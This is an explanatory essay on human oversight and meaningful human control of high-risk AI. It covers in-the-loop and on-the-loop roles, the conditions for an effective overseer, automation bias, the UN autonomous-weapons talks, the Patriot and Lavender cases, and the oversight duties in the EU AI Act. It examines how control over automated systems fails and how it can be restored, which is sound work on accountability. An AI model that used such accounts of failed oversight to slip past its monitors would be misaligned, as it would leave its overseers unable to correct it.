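# Meaningful human control over high-risk AI, and how a legal duty to restore it could work

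## What human oversight and meaningful human control mean

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means assigning people to monitor an AI system in use and to intervene to reduce the harm it may do. Many laws and policies require it for high-risk AI systems, which a law singles out because errors could seriously harm health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is a prominent example. Meaningful human control is a more demanding idea that came out of the debate over autonomous weapons. People have it when they can really change what a system does, understand enough to do so well, and fairly be held responsible for the result.

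Human oversight and meaningful human control both underlie proposals for a duty to restore control, which is a legal obligation to be able to stop a system, override it or return its task to people when needed. "Control" has several meanings here, and an example makes them easier to tell apart.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a hospital tool that analyses CT scans of the head for bleeding in the brain. The tool highlights suspect regions, gives a probability of haemorrhage and moves suspicious scans up the radiologists' reading list. A radiologist then studies the images, accepts or rejects the tool's finding, and signs the report that other doctors act on. A missed bleed can delay surgery, and a false alarm can lead to unnecessary treatment.

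### In the loop and on the loop

A system with a human in the loop cannot act until a person decides, while a system with a human on the loop acts unless a person steps in. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. They distinguish the two by asking whether the process would still produce an output without the person.

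The hospital has both arrangements. The radiologist is in the loop for the diagnosis, because no report goes out without a signature, but only on the loop for the order in which patients get attention, because the reading list reorders itself. Asking whether a human is in the loop therefore makes sense only for a specific decision, not for the system as a whole.

A small design change can turn a person's approval into a veto. Suppose the tool's draft report went out after ten minutes unless a radiologist objected. The radiologist might do the same work as before, but if they were busy or absent, the report would go out anyway. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's well-known 2000 scale of automation puts approval at level 5 and a timed veto at level 6. Baum and Laux object that the scale treats the step between them as one more increment, when it is a change of kind.

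A person can be in the loop without overseeing anything, as when a radiologist signs whatever the tool proposes. Baum and Laux go further and argue that oversight is always an on-the-loop role, because an overseer checks a process from outside, while a person whose signature the process needs is part of it. This is a proposal about terminology, and a hospital could hardly follow it strictly, since the reporting radiologist is often the only person who can check the tool in time. They accept that one person may hold both roles, but recommend adding an independent overseer further removed from the process and designing the system to show where the operator's judgement departs from independent benchmarks.

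### One output, a running system and the decision to deploy

What an overseer can control depends on how far they are from the individual decision. In the hospital that Gaube and colleagues describe, the radiologist corrects a single report. The clinical lead can suspend the tool for a whole class of cases and report problems to the vendor. A governance committee can restrict the tool to certain patient groups, and a regulator can withdraw the tool's approval.

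These powers cannot replace one another, because some faults are visible in a single case and others only across many. A radiologist who sees one missed bleed may blame a bad image. Only someone reviewing months of cases will see that the misses cluster in one patient group or began after a software update. But that reviewer cannot help the patient who is being scanned now.

Baum and Laux make the same distinction by timing. Only a person who can act before an output takes effect can change that output. Someone who reviews logs afterwards can change the system's future behaviour, and someone who sets limits in advance can change what the system is allowed to do. When a system acts too fast for anyone to follow, advance limits may be the only control left. They give the example of automatic emergency braking, which no driver can correct in the moment, though people can adjust its sensitivity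 beforehand.

### What oversight should achieve

Gaube and colleagues define oversight as a deliberate activity by people who are assigned and trained to do it. Several people at different levels usually share the work. They monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective if it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so a hospital cannot demonstrate it just by listing someone on a rota. However, the definition requires only that risk be "sufficiently" mitigated, and they set no threshold.

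They rank three goals from least to most demanding. The first is handover, the transfer of a running task from the system to a person. If the tool's server fails, for example, radiologists go back to reading scans unaided. Handover works only if somebody knows when it is needed. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), warns against assuming that automated systems will pass unusual cases to a person, since they are often poor at detecting cases they can't handle. For example, the tool may score a scan taken just after brain surgery as confidently as any other.

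The next goal is error detection. The tool is running normally but has marked a bright spot as blood when it is a harmless calcification, and the radiologist has to notice the mistake.

The most demanding goal is synergy, in which the radiologist and the tool together do better than either would alone. This requires the radiologist to both reject wrong outputs and accept correct ones, because overruling a correct output adds an error. The EDPS calls it misleading to assume that combining people and machines achieves synergy. It quotes a warning from Crootof and colleagues that such hybrids can produce "the worst of both worlds", in which human slowness delays the machine and human bias makes it less consistent.

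### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that four conditions are each necessary, and together sufficient, for an overseer to be effective: causal power, epistemic access (knowing enough about the situation), self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power is the ability to make a difference to the system or its effects. Suppose the tool pages the surgical team directly, and the team starts preparing the patient before the radiologist has opened the scan. Her later correction changes little beyond the record. Sterz and colleagues call such controls "pseudo-options". Other examples are broken stop buttons and overseer input that a workplace ignores by default. An overseer can also lack causal power because the chance to override lasts only a fraction of a second.

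Suppose instead that her corrections do count, but nobody has told her that the tool performs badly when a patient moves during the scan. She lacks epistemic access because she knows how to override the tool but not when she should. She needs only enough knowledge to recognise the risk and an action that would reduce it. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong, undermines this condition. Sterz and colleagues point out that people have good reason to turn their attention elsewhere when a system nearly always works, which makes the problem worst with the most reliable tools.

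Self-control means that the overseer can choose any of the available actions and carry it through. A radiologist may lack it when exhausted at the end of a night shift, or when rested but doing a job so uneventful that, in Sterz and colleagues' phrase, a "normal person cannot help but let their mind wander". They count this as a failure of the oversight itself, so the remedy is to redesign the job rather than to tell people to concentrate.

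The last condition is fitting intentions, meaning that the overseer wants to do the job. A radiologist may have the power, knowledge and alertness to override a doubtful result, but let it stand because her department judges her on how many reports she finishes and demands a written justification for every override. Sterz and colleagues describe both the conflict of roles and the paperwork that deters intervention. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) builds on their conditions and suggests that more motivating and satisfying work would make fitting intentions more likely, though it would not stop someone with bad intentions.

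On this account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control are also the conditions for moral responsibility. Sterz and colleagues therefore equate effectiveness with moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. So a hospital cannot make the radiologist responsible by writing her name into a protocol. If she lacks any of the three conditions, she can neither prevent the harm nor fairly take the blame for it. Gaube and colleagues warn of this outcome, an illusion of control in which the overseer serves as a scapegoat for designers and managers.

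The weakness of the account is that its conditions are vague. Power and knowledge must be "sufficient" and intentions "fitting", and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave these words undefined because a factory robot and an admissions tool have different requirements. They also decline to say how much effectiveness is enough. That is reasonable in a definition, but a law that used these conditions would have to specify what they require for each kind of system.

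### Tracking and tracing

The four conditions describe a person, while Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, consider the whole arrangement of people, machines and rules. They argue that someone in the loop lacks control if that person can influence only the parts that matter least, or merely presses a button when a light goes on. They start from the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is truly their own. From this they derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

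The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. Testing it means asking how the system would behave if those reasons or facts were different. For example, a tool that checks scans for bleeds should flag a scan that shows a bleed but not the same scan without one, across a realistic range of patients and machines. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate failure with an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies. It had learned to look for snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

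A brain-scan tool could fail in the same way. Suppose it had learned to recognise the portable scanner that a hospital uses for its sickest patients. Its results would look excellent until the hospital began using that scanner for routine cases. Even with a careful radiologist at the screen throughout, the system would fail the tracking test. The hospital could address this without a better algorithm by confining the tool to the kinds of scan on which it has proved reliable. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that people can change a system's surroundings as well as the system itself, for instance by giving automated cars their own lanes.

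The main objection to tracking is that it leaves open whose reasons count. Emergency doctors may want above all to miss no bleeds, radiologists may want fewer false alarms, and managers may want speed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concede this. They also concede that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad ends, as when a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack.

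Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, goes further and argues that reasons often fail to single out one best choice, even when everyone agrees on them. For example, two patients might be waiting for one radiologist, the older with a clear flag and the younger with a doubtful flag but worse symptoms. There may be good reasons to read either scan first and no common scale for weighing them. The tool must still rank the patients, and its score suggests more precision than the reasons support. The objection applies far more to ranking than to detection, because whether a scan shows blood has a correct answer. It is strongest where a system allocates something scarce, such as the donor organs in one of Kozlovski's examples.

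The tracing condition requires that the system's conduct be traceable to at least one person who designs or uses it. That person must be in a position to understand both what the system can do and what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold them to account for it. Suppose the tool's developers know that it misses bleeds in blurred images but assume that radiologists will catch them. The radiologists accept that diagnosis is their responsibility but believe that the tool copes well with blur. The condition is not met, because the necessary understanding is divided between the two groups and no one person has all of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between the programmers of a weapon and the officers who use it.

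Kozlovski objects that the tracing condition does not specify what "understand" means. It could mean knowing how the system usually behaves or having expert knowledge of its inner logic. He discusses a thought experiment by Baum and colleagues about Herbert, a manager who rejects a job applicant on the advice of an accredited hiring system. The system is biased against Black women, and Herbert cannot see this. Herbert can explain why he trusted the system but not why it recommended rejecting her, so he does little more than pass on its recommendation. The radiologist is better placed because she can look at the scan and form her own view.

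In practice, to "understand" her tool means knowing its tested error rates and the conditions in which it fails, because an inspector can check whether a named person knows these things. The philosophical account does not supply such details. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* starts from the observation that the concept still lacks explicit guidelines for safety-critical systems.

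### Stopping, overriding and taking over

"Restoring control" can mean any of three actions, and they need different things.

| Action | In the hospital | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the system | Switch the tool off; the list returns to order of arrival | A working switch, authority to use it, and a safe state |
| Override a decision | Reject one flag and sign a different report | Time before the output takes effect, and grounds to disagree |
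| Take over the task | Read every scan without the tool | Enough people with current skill and a grasp of the situation |

A safe state is a condition in which people can leave the system without it causing further harm, such as a car parked off the road. Because scans keep arriving, switching off the brain-scan tool is safe only if enough radiologists can take over. Gaube and colleagues give air traffic control as a harder case, since controllers cannot pause aircraft in flight while they fix a software problem.

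An override has the opposite limitation. It corrects one result but leaves the fault in place, where it can affect the next patient. A law that requires "control" without saying which action it means encourages the least demanding interpretation, which is to provide a stop button even if no one can safely press it.

None of the three actions puts the patient in control. The overseer has agency when they have the authority to depart from what the system proposes and are free in practice to use it. According to the EDPS, operators often lack that freedom because they fear the consequences of overriding a system that turns out to be right, or because they feel unqualified to question its output. The person affected has agency in a different sense, which requires knowing that a system played a part, being able to object, and being able to have a person look again. The EDPS notes that people do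 not always know that an automated decision concerns them, and a patient whose scan has been moved down the list is unlikely to find out.

Sometimes one person has both kinds of agency. Gaube and colleagues describe automated insulin delivery, in which a patient with diabetes can refuse a suggested dose or suspend the automation and go back to manual control. When the patient is a small child, a parent does this, so the person controlling the system is no longer the person it treats. Likewise, better equipment for a radiologist gives the patient more protection but doesn't give the patient a say.

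### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Automation itself makes taking over harder. *Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), is the classic statement of this problem. It is about industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She observed that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with an arbitrary collection of other duties, including emergencies that no one could specify in advance.

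Operators lose the skill for those emergencies while they are only monitoring. Studies of plant operators had shown that experienced operators bring a process to a new level in a few smooth actions, while novices make it swing around the target. These skills decay without use, so an expert who has only been monitoring may perform like a novice when taking over. A plant that needs manual control is usually behaving abnormally, so the operator needs more skill than normal at that point. Knowledge also becomes harder to retrieve when it is rarely used.

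The operator also lacks a current picture of the plant and has no time to form one when they have to act at once. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

Bainbridge also doubted that people could monitor automated systems reliably. Experiments on vigilance had shown that when very little happens on a display, even highly motivated people cannot keep watching it for more than about half an hour. An alarm can remove the need to watch, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. More fundamentally, if a company installs a computer because it decides better than the operator, the operator cannot check its decisions as they happen, and Bainbridge called monitoring it "an impossible task".

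Radiologists at the hospital stay in practice if they read each scan before seeing the tool's result. If they read only the scans that the tool flags, they gradually lose the habit of finding a faint bleed unprompted, and their younger colleagues never acquire it. If the hospital then switched the tool off after ten years, people who had never worked without it would have to read every scan. Bainbridge feared the same in the plants of her day, where former manual operators were relying on skills that the next generation would not have.

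Bainbridge's paper is a short argument based on other people's studies, and it gives no estimate of how fast a radiologist's skill would decline. But Gaube and colleagues treat the loss of expertise as a present danger in safety-critical work, citing among others an observational study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). If they and Bainbridge are right, handover should not be ranked as the least demanding goal of oversight, because it requires skills that people have no occasion to practise when the system works well.

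Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. She also said that automatic systems should fail obviously, and that shutdown should be automatic where it is simple and cheap. The most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, she added, because their operators rarely have to step in. For failures that unfold within seconds, she thought that no amount of training would help and that only a reliable automatic response would work. If engineers could not provide one, and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she advised against building the plant.

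## Weapons: where the demand for meaningful human control arose

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate through Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty provision that requires states to review new weapons for legality. In April 2013 the group published a briefing on British policy towards autonomous weapons and called for meaningful human control over individual attacks. In this debate, an autonomous weapon is one that selects and attacks a target without human intervention, such as a drone that circles an area until its software recognises a tank.

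Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, who was one of the group's founders, set out the reasoning in a 2016 paper for UN delegates. Hardly anyone accepts a machine that applies force without human control, and it is not enough for a person to press a fire button whenever a computer prompts them, with no real idea of what is going on. Roff and Moyes said that control requires predictable technology, accurate information for the user, a chance to act in time, and someone who is accountable for the result. They admitted that "appropriate" or "effective" could have replaced "meaningful", and that states would have to negotiate the details whichever word was used.

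States have done that negotiating under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members first discussed autonomous weapons in 2014, and a Group of Governmental Experts has met since 2017. The CCW works by consensus, so a single member can block a decision. In 2023 the members told the group to draft elements of an "instrument", without settling whether it would be binding.

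### What states agreed in 2026

The draft *Rolling text* (December 2025) of the GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over these weapons. Under the measures it listed, a human must assess the legal obligations, and users must be able to anticipate and control the weapon's effects, for instance by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. The system must not significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention.

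The draft also had a rudimentary duty to restore control. It said states should make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it has a mechanism to destroy or neutralise itself. The "and/or" means that a weapon nobody can recall would comply if it destroyed itself after an hour. This might limit the damage, but an officer who saw a school bus still could not call off the attack.

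In the group's final session, which began on 31 August 2026, the chair proposed reversing the phrase to "control and human judgment". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session, records why delegates cared about the order. Israel supported the change because the old wording suggested that humans would keep controlling a weapon in operation. In its view, people can also exercise judgment when they design a weapon, plan the mission and decide to activate it. Britain added that lawful use may require other kinds of control besides human mechanisms. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted "human" to apply to both nouns, which would make it harder to count software limits alone as control.

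Singapore objected to a proposal that people remain able to act on their judgment throughout the operation. Its example was air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and an operator is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) offered a way round this objection. It told the session that international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. They can exercise much of the required control beforehand by limiting where, when and against what the weapon operates.

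Sari (2026), a working paper on target selection, gives a reason to doubt that advance limits are enough. The duty to verify a target applies to the particular person or object that the weapon engages, so nobody can fully meet it when switching the weapon on. How serious this gap is depends largely on the target. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) compares a tank with a civilian bus that has temporarily carried troops. The tank will still be a military target when the weapon reaches it, but the bus may have gone back to civilian use. The ICRC therefore wanted to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature and to ban autonomous weapons that target people. An earlier draft had included the limit, but the 2026 draft dropped it, and neither draft included the ban.

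The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparatory meeting that followed, records the chair explaining that the report requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law that applies in armed conflict. The report also specifies how people exercise that control and judgment. The group made large concessions to reach consensus. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) found that the final version no longer mentioned design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), relaying a Washington Post investigation, adds that the United States and Russia forced the removal of a requirement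 for humans to review targets selected by AI.

The loss of predictability and reliability weakens the human control that remains, because nobody can control effects they cannot anticipate. The ICRC, in its working paper, called both requirements essential to meaningful human control.

Some states also recorded narrow readings of the remaining wording. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey said that the phrase "control and human judgment" sets no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. Russia said that human control is important but that each state should choose the forms and methods of that control. So states have agreed that there must be control but not on how much.

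The report then went to the CCW's review conference in Geneva. The UN General Assembly, in resolution 80/57, had asked members to work towards completing the elements "with a view to future negotiations", and by September, 76 states supported negotiating binding rules. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority at first backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By two o'clock on the last night, the proposed text was an offer to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both had been removed.

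On 21 November the conference decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but left the instrument's content and legal status open. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the result to American and Russian opposition. The decision sets no level of human control, so the non-binding September report remains the most detailed agreed text. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on 3 December, renewed the call for a ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people.

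### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The United States had its own formula before Article 36 published its briefing. The Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and updated it in January 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most new autonomous weapons must pass a review by senior officials before development and again before fielding. A weapon must also complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended or, if it cannot, break off or seek further input from the operator.

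American officials preferred "judgment" because a person can exercise it without steering the weapon. A commander who studies a target and then launches a homing missile has used judgment, although nobody controls the missile in flight. The officials chose "appropriate" because they thought no single level of judgment suits every weapon. For example, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), a system that shoots down drones in a high-threat area may need less real-time human input than a munition loitering over a city. At the March 2026 session, the US delegation refused the term "human control" outright and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

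Two further American arguments are that a new rule is unnecessary and that it would be one-sided. The first is that the law of armed conflict already requires human judgment to distinguish combatants from civilians, weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and take precautions. This argument depends on agreement about what existing law requires, and the disputes of 2026 showed that there is little. The second is that a fixed standard would bind the states that accept it while their adversaries ignored it. The same objection applies to most arms control treaties, and states have concluded many of them anyway.

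Supporters of meaningful human control reply that "appropriate" lets the military that uses a weapon decide how much judgment the weapon needs. Under their own formula, outsiders can dispute whether the people involved could have changed the result. The formula also ties control to responsibility, so that when an attack kills civilians, someone understood the weapon well enough to answer for it. The United States objects that a rigid version would force operators into constant manual control and slow them down against fast threats. That is a fair objection to a demand for continuous supervision, but it does not apply to the ICRC's version, which allows people to control effects through limits they set in advance.

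Both formulas are vague. "Meaningful" has no agreed threshold, and the ICRC acknowledged that even the detailed measures in the UN draft set no numerical limit on the area or duration of an operation. "Appropriate" is vaguer in one respect, because the United States considers the lack of a fixed threshold a merit. An officer could not use either formula to determine whether one minute is enough time to approve a strike.

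The two may also be closer in practice than they appear in diplomacy. DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argues in *The End of the Loop* that the Defense Department already applies a standard of meaningful human control to targeting, though disjointedly, and should adopt it openly. DiNapoli wants the department to stop asking whether a human is in the loop, because the answer depends on where one draws the loop and doesn't show the quality of the person's involvement.

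The directive may soon change. Xinhua correspondent Tan (2026) reports in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* that President Trump signed a memorandum in June 2026 ordering an update within 90 days, and that the government had published no new version by late September.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

An investigator can test these formulas against a real decision by asking whether the people involved had time to act before the weapon took effect, good enough information to disagree with the machine, and the authority to refuse. These questions cover much of the causal power and epistemic access that an effective overseer needs.

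The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks incoming aircraft and missiles, classifies them and can fire on them automatically. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both people aboard. The battery's crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their screen showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They electronically queried the aircraft's identification system and received no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in what they believed was self-defence.

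The British board of inquiry blamed several factors. The Patriot's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they covered the many types in use around the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The crew's training had focused on generic threats and had not taught them to spot false alarms. Their communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace that other units had. The Tornado's identification system had probably failed. The board also thought that if the crew had waited longer to fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

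On 2 April another Patriot engagement destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The system had shown a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), headquarters ordered the battery to bring its launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. The battery was in automatic mode, so the launchers fired as soon as they were ready, without anyone having decided to shoot.

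The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in a 2005 report. It criticised the identification equipment, the poor sharing of information between units, and a largely automatic way of operating in which crews learned to trust the software. The designers had prepared the system for heavy missile attacks, but in 2003 it faced nine ballistic missiles among some 41,000 coalition sorties, so nearly everything in the sky was friendly.

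The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had the authority to hold fire. They had little time, but their main problem was information, since the screen, the failed query and their training all led them to the same wrong conclusion. A working data link and narrower classification criteria might have saved the aircraft, while an easier way to stop the launch would not have. Other people would have had to provide the link and the criteria before the battery went into action. At Karbala the weak point was authority, because the people in charge did not know that an order to prepare would also be an order to fire.

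The case also qualifies Singapore's argument. Air defence may leave no time for human intervention, but that makes the advance work on classification and operating modes more important. Under the American formula, the army could have called the crew's minute of judgment appropriate to a fast threat. The problem would have been easier to see under the ICRC's test, because the battery's users could not anticipate what it would attack.

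### The reported 20-second approvals

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli army had used an AI tool called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza. His sources, six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, said that the tool had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians early in the war. Officers spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was a man. One source described the human role as a rubber stamp. According to the report, the army knew from a sample that the tool was wrong in about 10% of cases, but it did not require officers to examine the underlying intelligence or why the tool had marked someone.

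The Israeli army denied this. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the definitions in international law and army directives.

If the officers' account is accurate, a person was in the loop for every strike and control still failed. At 20 seconds a name, a single officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If the 10% error rate held across the list, about 3,700 people were on it wrongly, and checking that a target was male would have caught few of them. The officers could formally reject a target, but they had neither the evidence nor the time to find a reason to. Unlike the Patriot crew, they were mostly not facing a missile due to land in a minute. They were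 short of time because of the number of targets and the pace that commanders wanted, and the army could have changed both.

If the army's account is accurate, analysts had the information and authority they needed, and the number of seconds an officer spent on final approval matters much less. The public evidence does not settle whether it is accurate, because the officers spoke anonymously and the army has not released records that outsiders could check. Logs of how long each review took, what the analyst opened and how often analysts rejected a name would come close to settling it, but neither formula requires anyone to keep them.

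The Lieber Institute's essay treats the reporting as a warning about the American standard. Human judgment that works in short, narrow engagements can come to exist in name only when a machine supplies targets faster than people can consider them. The same could happen under a rule of meaningful human control that did not limit the volume of targets.

Lavender also exposes a gap in the UN text. The group defined an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a person intervening. A Patriot in automatic mode seems to fit this definition, but a tool that recommends names to an officer does not, even if the officer does very little. The requirement that humans review targets selected by AI would have come closest to covering such a tool, but it was dropped in the final negotiations.

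### Who sets the level

No treaty is in force, so national policy largely determines how much human control is required. In 2026 Anthropic, a Pentagon supplier that makes the AI model Claude, tried to add limits by contract. It refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough for weapons that operate without human involvement. According to the Lieber Institute, the Pentagon insisted on access for "any lawful use" and resisted restrictions beyond those in law and its own policy.

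A developer may know better than the military where its model fails, so the military has good reason to listen to its warnings. But the developer does not command the operation or bear legal responsibility for the attack, and a military can hardly plan around limits that vary by supplier. The weakness in the Pentagon's position is that the law of armed conflict sets no specific level of human control, so a contract that permits every lawful use lets the department decide how much control to require.

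The Pentagon reached an agreement with OpenAI that refers to existing policy requirements for human control. If such a clause follows the policy as it changes, the department can alter the required level of control by rewriting Directive 3000.09. The government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued in March 2026. Its lawsuits are about how the government treated it, so they are unlikely to decide how much human control a weapon needs. Congress could set a statutory minimum that neither a supplier nor the department could lower on its own.

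## The duty to regain control in European and Montana law

Outside the military, two legislatures, the European Parliament in 2020 and the Montana Legislature in 2025, drafted an explicit duty to regain control of AI systems. Neither draft became law as written. The EU instead adopted the human oversight rules of the AI Act, which do not yet apply, and Montana reduced the duty to a requirement to write a policy.

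### From "at any time" to "when needed"

The European Parliament cannot introduce legislation itself but can ask the European Commission to propose it. In 2020 the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee prepared a request for a regulation on the ethics of AI and robotics. The first version, by the Spanish Socialist Ibán García del Blanco, called for technology that allows "the retrieval of human control at any time", according to Statewatch's *Draft report with recommendations to the Commission*.

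Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, proposed replacing "at any time" with "when needed". Parltrack's *Activities of Axel VOSS related to 2020/2012(INL)* lists the change twice, once for the resolution and once for the draft regulation attached to it, and the committee's final text has "when needed" in both places. Voss gave no reason for the change in his amendments. He also wanted to confine the regulation to high-risk technology and to "avoid the creation of unnecessary burdens", so he may have thought a permanent ability to take over would be one such burden.

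The change matters more to an overseer than to an engineer. Nobody can predict when people will need control, so under either wording a developer would always have to keep a way to regain it available. But while "at any time" would let a radiologist switch off the hospital's brain-scan tool without giving a reason, "when needed" would let the hospital reply that there was no need, and the draft did not settle who decides. The newer wording does have the advantage of not requiring control when using it would be dangerous, for example halfway through automatic emergency braking.

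The European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020) contains the full draft regulation in an annex. Under recital 10, complexity should never prevent deployers or users from being able to "trigger a fail-safe shutdown", alter or halt a system's operation, or "revert to a previous state restoring safe functionalities". An earlier version of the recital mentioned only altering and halting.

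Reverting to a previous state does not necessarily restore human control. If an update made the brain-scan tool miss bleeds, the hospital could reinstall last year's version, but software would still be analysing the scans.

Recitals explain a law but are not binding by themselves. The matching operative provision is Article 7(2), which would have required high-risk technologies to allow people to regain "full human control" when needed, including by altering or halting them. In Article 7(1), the older phrase "at any time" still applied to oversight. Article 8 would have required a fall-back plan for safety and security risks, and a way to disable faulty functions temporarily and return to a safe earlier state. National authorities would have assessed whether high-risk technologies complied.

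Article 7 had no time limit. It also did not make any particular party responsible, whereas Article 8 required the developer, deployer or user to demonstrate that a technology had the safety features listed there. Under Article 7, a hospital and its supplier could each have argued that regaining control was the other's job.

Parliament adopted the request on 20 October 2020 by 559 votes to 44, with 88 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020). The Commission responded in April 2021 with its own proposal, which became the AI Act in 2024. A footnote to the Act's recitals cites Parliament's resolution, but the Act contains no general duty to regain control.

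### What the provider must build

The AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops an AI system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. For the brain-scan tool, the supplier is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. Article 14 is mainly about the provider.

Article 14(1) of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that they "can be effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). Under Article 14(2), this oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights during normal use and foreseeable misuse, especially risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements.

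Under Article 14(3), providers can achieve this by building a measure into the system where technically feasible, specifying one for the deployer to carry out, or doing both. For example, the supplier of the brain-scan tool could program it to reject blurred images, or tell hospitals to have a radiologist check each blurred image first. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. A law that covers both exam-scoring software and medical devices needs some flexibility, but this flexibility also lets a provider pass the difficult parts of oversight to a customer that may not have the staff for them.

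Article 14(4) lists what the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Under points (a) to (c), which concern knowledge, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, and interpret the output correctly. Under points (d) and (e), which the European Commission's *Article 14* gives in full, they must also be able to act, by deciding not to use the system, by disregarding, overriding or reversing its output, and by intervening in its operation or stopping it.

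The requirement on automation bias is weak. Someone who knows about the bias can still follow a wrong recommendation, and a provider might try to comply by putting a warning in the manual.

Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares faces in a crowd with a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This is the only part of Article 14 that always requires people in the loop. Lawmakers can waive the two-person rule in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, and police and border agencies are among the most likely users of these systems.

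A provider cannot avoid Article 14 by involving a person in a system's operation. Arthur Cox, an Irish law firm, reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk. The Act requires human involvement once a system is classified as high-risk.

### What the deployer must staff

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Authority matters because a stop button is of little use to someone who is not allowed to press it. Support could include enough time and relief from other duties, but the Act does not define it, and Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

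Together, Articles 14 and 26 cover most of the causal power and epistemic access that an effective overseer needs in Sterz and colleagues' account, but much less of the self-control and fitting intentions. Neither article mentions fatigue, or targets that reward a radiologist for leaving the tool's findings unchanged.

Article 26(5) also requires deployers to suspend a system's use if risks or malfunctions arise. VDE, the German association for electrical engineering, includes this among deployers' oversight tasks. This suspension duty is the closest the Act comes to requiring the use of the stop function, while Article 14 requires only that overseers have one.

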